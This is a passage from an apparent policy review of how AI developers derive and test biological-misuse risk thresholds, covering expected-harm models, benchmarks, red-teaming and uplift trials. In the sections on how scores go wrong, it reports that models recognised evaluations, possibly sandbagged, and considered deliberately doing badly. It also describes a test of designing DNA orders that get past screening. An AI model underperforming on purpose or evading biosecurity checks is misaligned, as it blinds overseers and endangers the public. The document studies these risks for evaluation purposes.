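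To find a threshold, an analyst would start with the tolerable rise in P and identify the hardest task a model could solve without exceeding it. In the invented example, the tolerable rise is 10 in a million. If the experts thought that a model able to solve the third task would raise P by 4 in a million, and one able to solve the fourth would raise it by 30 in a million, the threshold would lie between those two tasks. With the higher figures for N and H, the tolerable rise would be only 0.1 in a million, and a model able to solve the third task would raise P by 40 times that amount.

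Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation for step 6. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. A developer could use the resulting spread of totals to say, for example, that it is 90% confident that annual damage will stay below some amount. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread of outcomes. The simulation will therefore probably underestimate the total where rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, which is how most people picture biological attacks. They recommend modelling such events separately.

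As a small check on the process, they also falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch bad numbers in a field with plenty of data, though they tested only one reviewer.

Others have attempted similar conversions for biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events to estimate added risk from capability test results. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a score calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step and weighting the result by expected casualties.

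### Applying the method to biology

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use expected harm to find a minimum threshold that every developer could share and outsiders could check. The group, which includes researchers from Brown University and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, applied the six steps to both cyberattacks and biological misuse.

For biology, they kept the civilian population as the target and varied the attacker and the type of agent. A novice with basic scientific training and a known agent corresponds to Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google's CBRN uplift level 1. An expert team with an enhanced or novel agent corresponds to Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical. They also included a semi-skilled attacker between these two, and state programmes, which they considered beyond the scope of the companies' thresholds.

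The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. At the planning stage, attackers mainly lack information, which language models are good at supplying. Later on, they mostly need hands-on skill, materials and equipment, and must get past institutions that are looking for them. Existing tests concentrate on planning and on the knowledge-dependent parts of one middle stage. The paper finds no agreed way to test what AI contributes to the two stages that lead up to and include release, where the potential consequences are greatest.

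Testers therefore know most about the stages where help may matter least, as in the table above. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the evidence, with large gains in information but small, uncertain gains over the whole process.

They give two reasons not to rely too heavily on the difficulty of the later stages. First, at some stages an attacker can choose between several routes, and only one has to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. An analyst who counts only one route will underestimate P. Second, the practical barriers may be weakening as biological design software and laboratory automation improve. They therefore regard the protection from the hardest stages as temporary and in need of monitoring.

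They did not give a number for biology. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare in modern times that they put the base rate at effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. They assigned no values to N or H and worked only on the structure of P.

Two kinds of evidence are missing. The first is a test that covers the whole process, that researchers across the field accept, and that models have not already mastered. The second is a set of expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, especially the hardest ones, made against an explicit baseline and with a method that several companies accept. Each existing study meets only some of these requirements. A RAND study had a baseline group with internet access only, but it scored whole plans rather than individual stages. Anthropic's trials come close to covering the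 full process, but they stay within the laboratory and are not open to independent replication. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this gap in connection with the EU's AI Act.

The authors describe what a threshold would look like if this evidence existed, but they do not set one. Experts would estimate the gain at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be met if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, the model raised P by more than a factor fixed in advance. Their example is a doubling, a signal Anthropic has used in its own trials. The gain would have to come mainly from the hardest stages, so that a model could not meet the threshold just by being good at planning. The model would also first need strong scores on tests of practical laboratory knowledge, which the authors think models already achieve on one such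 test.

The 90th-percentile rule is cautious, because one simulation in ten would be enough to trigger the threshold. Using a ratio is harder to justify in terms of expected harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring added risk in absolute terms, which can give a very different answer. In the table, doubling the chance of completing stage 4 would raise P from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million. That is 1% of the tolerated rise, yet any larger increase would trigger the proposed threshold. A ratio does have a practical advantage, because if the model changes neither N nor H, both cancel out and nobody has to estimate them. But without N and H, the threshold no longer corresponds to a particular amount of harm, as the derivation intended.

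### How access changes the estimate

The same model poses different risks depending on who can use it and how. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which they call an exposure scalar:

harm under given access conditions = s × harm under public access

Public access through the developer's own service has an s of 1. Vetting users would lower it, and publishing the weights could raise it. The paper's cyber model calculates s by multiplying four factors and adding an allowance for leaks. The factors are whether attackers can get access, how much of the AI's capability they keep, how much work they can do with it and how often they escape detection.

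The formula also shows how effective safeguards would have to be. In the table, help with stage 4 alone leads to about 10 added deaths a year under public access. To meet the limit of one a year, s could be no higher than 0.1, so safeguards would have to remove at least 90% of the exposure. With help at stages 1 and 4, they would have to remove about 99%.

A single multiplier is a simplification, because vetting does not stop all attackers equally. In the cyber model, s for vetted access is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for state-backed ones, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers. Both values are assumptions, and the paper gives none for biology. A biological version would probably also need separate values for novices and expert teams.

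A developer should assess capability first and use s only to decide which forms of access are acceptable. Otherwise, strong safeguards could make a dangerous model appear incapable, as refusals could under xAI's 2025 framework.

### Objections and replies

**There are almost no historical cases.** Murray and colleagues reply that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is very loose. A hypothetical thirty years without a successful attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only average rates above about one attack every ten years. At 10,000 deaths per attack, that would still allow 1,000 expected deaths a year, a thousand times the tolerance in the example. The record would also come from a period when attackers had no access to the new model. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm.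 This would probably help more with estimating N than with estimating the chance of completing the hardest stages. Even the stages that researchers can study safely are hard to measure, because results vary between settings and depend on unwritten laboratory skill, as experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

**The method expresses guesses as figures.** *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to recent or much-discussed events, and few people know both AI and biological weapons well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to the six-step method, had nine experts estimate uplift, though cybersecurity has far more specialists. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of experts, and the models' estimates closely followed those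 of one of two human groups. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were uneasy about this substitution but wanted researchers to test it because human experts are scarce and expensive.

Defenders reply that companies already make such guesses whenever they judge that an AI model helps "significantly", and that putting numbers on the guesses at least makes them easier to correct. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts will know to revise it. This check works for cybercrime, where attacks are common. In the biological example, an AI model at the limit would cause one extra successful attack every 10,000 years, and one a hundred times over the limit would cause one every century. Several years without an attack would not distinguish between the two. Estimates for individual stages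 are easier to check, because experts can predict the result of a harmless trial before it takes place.

Estimates can also disagree even with more data. In their work on cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance of completing one kind of attack in two ways. A model's results on a simulated network gave 60%, and multiplying estimates for each phase gave 8.4%. They reported this sevenfold difference as an open problem. A biological estimate could easily be further off, and there would be no simulated attack to compare it with.

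**A company could choose the estimates that suit it.** Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on risk gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, having regulators make their own estimates, and asking different people about different stages. The last suggestion would make it harder for any one assessor to influence the total, but it conflicts with the method of Murray and colleagues, who keep the same experts throughout because estimating one part of a scenario helps people estimate the rest. Their approach also suits the chain rule, because each probability applies only to attackers who have passed the earlier stages. Separate assessors would need a clear description of those attackers.

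**The calculation leaves out benefits and defence.** In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues set the value of AI to defenders at zero, so they estimate gross harm. They then tested what would happen if better defences cancelled up to three-quarters of the harm from the most common attacks. The estimated harm from public access to the most capable models remained well above their reference level. They did not run this test for biology, where they had no total to adjust. The formula could account for defence by lowering H. If better vaccines halved H in the invented example, the tolerable rise in P would double to 1 in 50,000. But H falls only once health services can use the new defences, whereas an attacker may be able to use the model straight away.

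Koessler and colleagues think benefits should be considered when setting the risk tolerance, since people may reasonably accept more risk from a technology that does more good. Maritime regulators have done this by borrowing a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would miss much of the value of a medical discovery, so a regulator would need another measure for AI in biology. The regulator would also have to decide whether to account for a vaccine that a model helped to develop by raising the tolerance or by lowering H, because doing both would relax the threshold twice for the same benefit.

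## Automated tests and expert review as evidence of capability

Most of what developers know about a model's biological abilities comes from automated tests that take hours or days to run, and from sessions in which specialists question the model. Neither method needs a comparison group of people working without the model. Low scores once gave developers a fairly good argument that a model was not dangerous. By 2026, the leading models were beating experts on some of these tests, and the scores had become much harder to interpret.

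### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), produced by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a multiple-choice virology exam with images in its questions. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treats any model that matches them as having notable ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, according to its *System Card*, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

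The VCT is relevant to CB-1 because it tests whether a model has specialist knowledge that people with basic technical training lack, but it doesn't test whether those people would know what to ask or could act on the answer.

LAB-Bench is a broader set of multiple-choice questions about ordinary research work, such as reading figures and finding faults in laboratory procedures. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used LAB-Bench to assess biological risk. By May 2026 the company had dropped it from its automated tests for biological risk and was using a successor, LABBench2, to measure general ability in the life sciences.

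ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can say how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. OpenAI uses an open-ended version, in which the model writes its own answer. This prevents lucky guesses, but a person or an automated grader then has to judge the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists this test alongside others on troubleshooting experiments, including one on virology.

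OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for its High threshold from those for Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, did slightly worse than before on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI still rated the model High.

### Longer tasks

An attacker would need a complete plan, so Anthropic also sets two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. Working as an agent, the model uses tools over many steps to design an entire complex process on paper. Anthropic scores the result against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, a fixed threshold that is not based on average human performance.

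Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 breaks these scores down. On the first task, the model scored 0.88 on one part, 0.87 on the other and 0.77 end to end. The end-to-end score is the product of the two part scores, as it is for the other three results in the same table, so a model would need about 0.89 on each part to reach 0.80.

The next table shows results for four Anthropic models from 2026. The last row covers a test of whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past DNA manufacturers' safety checks.

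| Test | Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Long task 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Long task 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| DNA screening | 10 of 10 targets | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The models rank differently from row to row. Opus 5 reached the benchmark on both long tasks, while Mythos 5 reached it on only one, even though Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable in biology.

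OpenAI has begun testing for the other half of its Critical threshold, in which a model does the laboratory work without human help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of a test by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory by designing the experiment, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes over what would be several weeks of work, with no human guidance once it had started. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, and a simulation can include only the mistakes its designers thought of.

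### Biological design tasks

CB-2 concerns novel weapons, so testers need evidence about original design work. Anthropic uses two harmless tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company.

In one test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment whose purpose the model does not know. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and the models have a similar limit. Anthropic checks whether a model's average over eight attempts beats three-quarters of the participants, and whether it beats the best of them.

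Mythos 5 and Opus 5 beat the three-quarters mark on both prediction and design, while Opus 4.8 beat it only on prediction. Few other biological tests have such a strong human comparison, but this one covers a few hours of computer work, whereas CB-2 also includes checking a design, producing the agent and releasing it.

In the other task, the model predicts which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. No human results exist, so Anthropic compares the model with a specialised program for analysing proteins. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 working from its own knowledge, which was better than the program, but 0.783 when it could also train on public data about a related virus. Anthropic took this drop as a sign that models still struggle with scientific strategy when a task is loosely defined.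 Two months later, Opus 5 was better at correcting for the misleading public data.

Anthropic calls both tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A team that could not do them probably could not design a novel agent, but they are only a small part of the work.

OpenAI has added two exploratory tests of originality. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model estimates how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. In the other, the model proposes new methods for solving problems in computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for.

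### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good that help is. They can follow up on a weak answer, change direction and notice errors that a rubric misses. Anthropic (2026) describes the fullest recent example in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model it offers only to vetted partners. Internal and external experts tested the model across the whole weapon development process. They used standard rubrics to score how much the model helped and how feasible the plans were, and looked especially at whether it could replace scarce expertise, which is the question behind CB-2.

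The experts found that the model greatly increased the speed and breadth of their research, and two biologists rated it equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. The experts also found serious weaknesses: the model proposed needlessly complicated designs, began with overoptimistic plans, and invented some citations and data. It often detected flaws that the experts had planted in a request but carried out the request anyway.

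These ratings come from a few people who both use the model and judge its help. The experts rated most of the scenarios they had produced with the model as feasible, but they were grading their own work. Specialists may also get more out of a model than novices would, because specialists can spot a bad answer and ask again. Expert ratings are therefore better evidence about CB-2 than about CB-1.

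Anthropic also ran an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Three were plant disease specialists, including two world leaders in relevant fields, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5 to produce a plan. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

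Anthropic calls this its strongest single piece of evidence relating to CB-2, and concludes that access to the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been on this task without it. With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance alone. The time saved is an estimate, since no team did the work without AI.

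For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI instead gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and asked them to seek sensitive ideas about biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for something to try. They concluded that the model was weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Short prompts also provide less evidence of what an expert could achieve with patient questioning, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is partly about experts.

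### Why a low score once cleared a model

Many of these tests began as a way to rule out danger. If a model fails a test of an ability that a harmful project requires, and the test is easier than the project, the model cannot carry out the project. Passing the test does not prove that the model can, because the project also requires many other abilities.

Passing a test can become weaker evidence of a dangerous ability as models improve, as an invented example shows. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and that a model with the ability would pass an easier test 99% of the time. If only 10% of models without the ability pass, a fail reduces the chance to about 0.3%, and a pass raises it to 71%. If models then improve so that 95% of those without the ability pass, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to about 21%. Researchers call a test saturated when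 scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models or provides much information about risk.

Anthropic still used this logic in 2025, when its *Claude 4.1 System Card* included a section of biological "rule-out evaluations" for the higher level of protection. A year later, Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the company's tests of AI research, and Anthropic said that these tests no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold. The biological tests for CB-1 have much the same problem. A developer can hardly argue that a model lacks important virology knowledge when its VCT score is more than double the experts' average.

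Test saturation matters less to Anthropic for CB-1, because it already applies the corresponding safeguards to its leading models by default. It has chosen to work on better tests for CB-2 instead of replacing the saturated CB-1 tests. A developer without those safeguards would have more reason to want a harder CB-1 test.

Once a test is saturated, a developer can still use it to compare a new model with one it has studied more thoroughly. Anthropic does this to decide whether a model needs expensive tests with human participants. The method depends on the scores ranking the models correctly, which they do not always do. For example, Opus 4.8 predicted RNA scores slightly better than Mythos Preview, with correlations of 0.786 and 0.768. But when Anthropic looked only at the top 5% of sequences, the ones a laboratory would choose to make, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, no better than chance, and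 Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

The new measure makes scientific sense, but Anthropic introduced it to explain a result that did not fit its view of the two models. It faced a similar problem with Opus 5, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. To support its judgement that Mythos 5 was stronger, the company cited a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Short tests would miss this weakness, but three runs in total are little evidence, and the final version of Opus 5 might have done better.

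### How scores go wrong

Weak elicitation can be hard to spot. On the first long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that the rubric rewarded. The model was probably no less capable, and an attacker could have asked it for more detail. Mythos 5 also did better on three of the four measures in the RNA task when it could study eight graded attempts by an earlier model. A real research team would learn from its failures in the same way, so a single attempt is likely to understate what the team could achieve.

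Contamination can instead inflate a score, because a model may remember questions or answers from its training data. In 2023, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a general benchmark, had been mixed into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. Both companies now try to prevent this by using unpublished biological data, such as Dyno's sequences and the academics' 21 results. Keeping the data secret also makes the tests harder for outsiders to repeat.

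Refusals can make test results understate a model's capability. Developers therefore run many biological tests on a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company thought this had only a small effect on its conclusions.

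SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much test results can depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's external classifiers switched off, and the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A tester with only the updated version would have learned nothing about the model's ability from that test, and might have recorded a score of zero. SecureBio also had a version with no biological safeguards, which let it examine capability separately.

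A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a real user. It might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging could have contributed to the slight fall in Astra's biology scores. There are more ordinary explanations, such as short answers, which lowered Mythos 5's scores. SecureBio's own benchmarks also showed some gains, some losses and no large change, though the model might have recognised those tests too.

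Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), although the model showed raised levels of awareness that it was being tested. The company also tried suppressing the internal signals associated with this awareness in Opus 4.8, and concluded that the awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. These checks were part of Anthropic's work on whether its models behave well, so they offer only indirect reassurance about biology scores. The risk from sandbagging is greatest when a developer relies on a low score to clear a model, because sandbagging would lower the score.

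Automated scripts and human reviewers can grade the same answer differently. In the DNA screening test, a script gave Mythos Preview no successes out of ten, compared with seven for the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff looked into the result and decided that the script had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. Anyone using the test to rule out danger would have cleared the stronger model and worried about the weaker one. Anthropic does not rely on this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the error came to light only because the score looked odd beside another model's, so an error that produced a plausible score could easily go unnoticed.

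Even if a test measures a model's written knowledge accurately, the score may not predict how much the model helps in the laboratory. In February 2026 Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues wrote that models were doing increasingly well on biology benchmarks but that it was still unclear whether they helped novices do better than they would with the internet alone, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One possible reason is that laboratory work depends partly on skills that aren't written down. SecureBio and RAND found another when they read the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A model that does well in exams might still give poor advice because exam questions usually include the facts needed to answer them, while a novice at the bench may describe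 the problem badly or leave out an important detail.

### What the tests are still good for

The speed of automated tests is a strong argument for keeping them. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That left OpenAI time to fix the missing refusals. By contrast, the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported ended after stronger models had appeared.

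The tests are also easy to repeat. Anthropic runs them on several versions of a model during training and reports the best score, which reduces the chance of missing an ability because one version performed poorly. Using the same questions over time makes sudden changes easier to see. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because differences in tools, time limits, safeguards and grading can change a score as much as a real difference in ability.

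The argument against basing a threshold on these tests is that they omit much of what the thresholds describe, including the deployment of a weapon. They also measure what a model can do by itself, whereas most of the thresholds concern what people can do with its help. Anthropic accepts that its automated tests may miss the risk from models becoming generally better at supporting biological research. In February 2026, Mowshowitz warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's assessment process was breaking down and was not on track to be reliable by the time of Opus 5. Anthropic's difficulty in ranking Opus 5 against Mythos 5 supports at least part of that criticism.

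A developer can still use the tests to decide when to investigate further. A sharp rise in scores, or a result that contradicts other evidence, is a good reason to bring in experts or run a trial with people. Low scores need the same scrutiny when a developer plans to use them as proof of safety, because most of the errors found in 2026 made models look less capable than they were.

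## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not. Unlike an automated test, it directly measures how much the model helps. By 2025, people with AI were doing clearly better than those without it at writing plans and answering questions. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, novices with AI completed the full series of core tasks no more often than novices without it.

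### How a trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups likely to be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

"Novice" has no standard meaning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Amazon's study of 527 people, required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in one. The definition used could affect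 the result. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners.

To keep the control group from using AI, Hong and colleagues supplied the computers and blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post, because advice from a human expert would also have distorted the comparison. Four of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

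The organisers should define success before they see any results. Graders usually score a document against a rubric in a planning trial, whereas an instrument can often measure whether the product is good enough in a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, but after the trial they lowered the success threshold for one task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. Nobody analysing the data knew at that point who had been in which group.

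Graders should not know which participants had access to AI. In this trial, two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before staff graded them. Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try.

### Trials of written plans

RAND published one of the first large uplift studies in January 2024. It asked 36 people, working in teams of three, to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how feasible the plans were, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The teams used public models that sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

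The same month, OpenAI reported a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each person had either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and OpenAI also supplied a research version of the model that refused less often. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, though they fit the idea that people with more training benefit more from a model.

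Anthropic found a much larger effect in a trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from the control group averaged 25% on the rubric, and plans from people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and a gain of five times or more would add significant risk. The result was just under the lower figure. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with ASL-3 protections.

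That caution was reasonable, because earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In groups that small, one or two unusually good plans could have moved the ratio across the 2.8 line. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold gain, the upper line, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that.

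In 2026 Anthropic ran a planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people who had doctorate-level training in biology. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without averaged 0.37, a significant difference, though the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The ratio of 1.7 is smaller than Claude Opus 4's, even though Mythos Preview is a much stronger model. The specialists scored higher without help, which left less room for a large ratio. Developers therefore cannot compare ratios from different trials unless the control groups are similar.

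### From paper to the laboratory

Before 2026, the few public trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein.

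Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would fall in the AI group by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the difference harder to interpret. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group, but its account of the second attempts implies a total of two.

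Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to find methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

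There were five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence representing the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three. The success rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
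| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants.

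The best evidence of a benefit was in growing cells, which the AI group did about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group, a significant difference. This result deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive, and because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups despite random assignment.

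Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets more people through the first step of a task will tend to stay ahead at the later ones. The pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress more than it helped them finish.

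Most forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for the core sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though nearly half of those who answered again did not change their estimate.

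### What the null result can rule out

A null result means little if the trial had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than expected. For example, the researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the control group would assemble the DNA, and only 18% did.

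With so few successes, only a very large effect would have been likely to show up. The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two groups would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the control and AI groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. For 80% power with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With rates of 6.6% and 22%, the standard error is

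√[(0.066 × 0.934)/76 + (0.22 × 0.78)/77] ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

Multiplying by 2.8 gives 15.4 points, so the AI group would have needed a true success rate of about 22%, more than three times the control group's 6.6%. That would mean about 17 successes, and the group had four. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. This lowers the multiplier to about 2.5 and the rate needed to about 20%, though the exact version of the test they chose is slightly stricter than this approximation.

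The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. The team calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. By the formula above, a trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this trial had.

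The null result therefore does not show that AI made no difference. But the results narrow the possible effects further than the trial's statistical power, which only describes what it was likely to find. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. A rise to 22% is very hard to reconcile with that interval, but a rise from 6.6% to 13% just fits within it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what these novices could do in eight weeks, but it is too imprecise to show whether a model meets a threshold set at a doubling of the success rate, like the one Anterola and colleagues gave as an example.

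Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate drawback) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). They put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than one chosen in advance.

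The statistical model directly estimated a 1.32-fold gain across the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Its 1.42-fold figure is a prediction for a new, typical task. Multiplying that figure across the three tasks, for a gain of about 2.9, would be wrong because it does not apply equally to each of them.

### Novices at a computer

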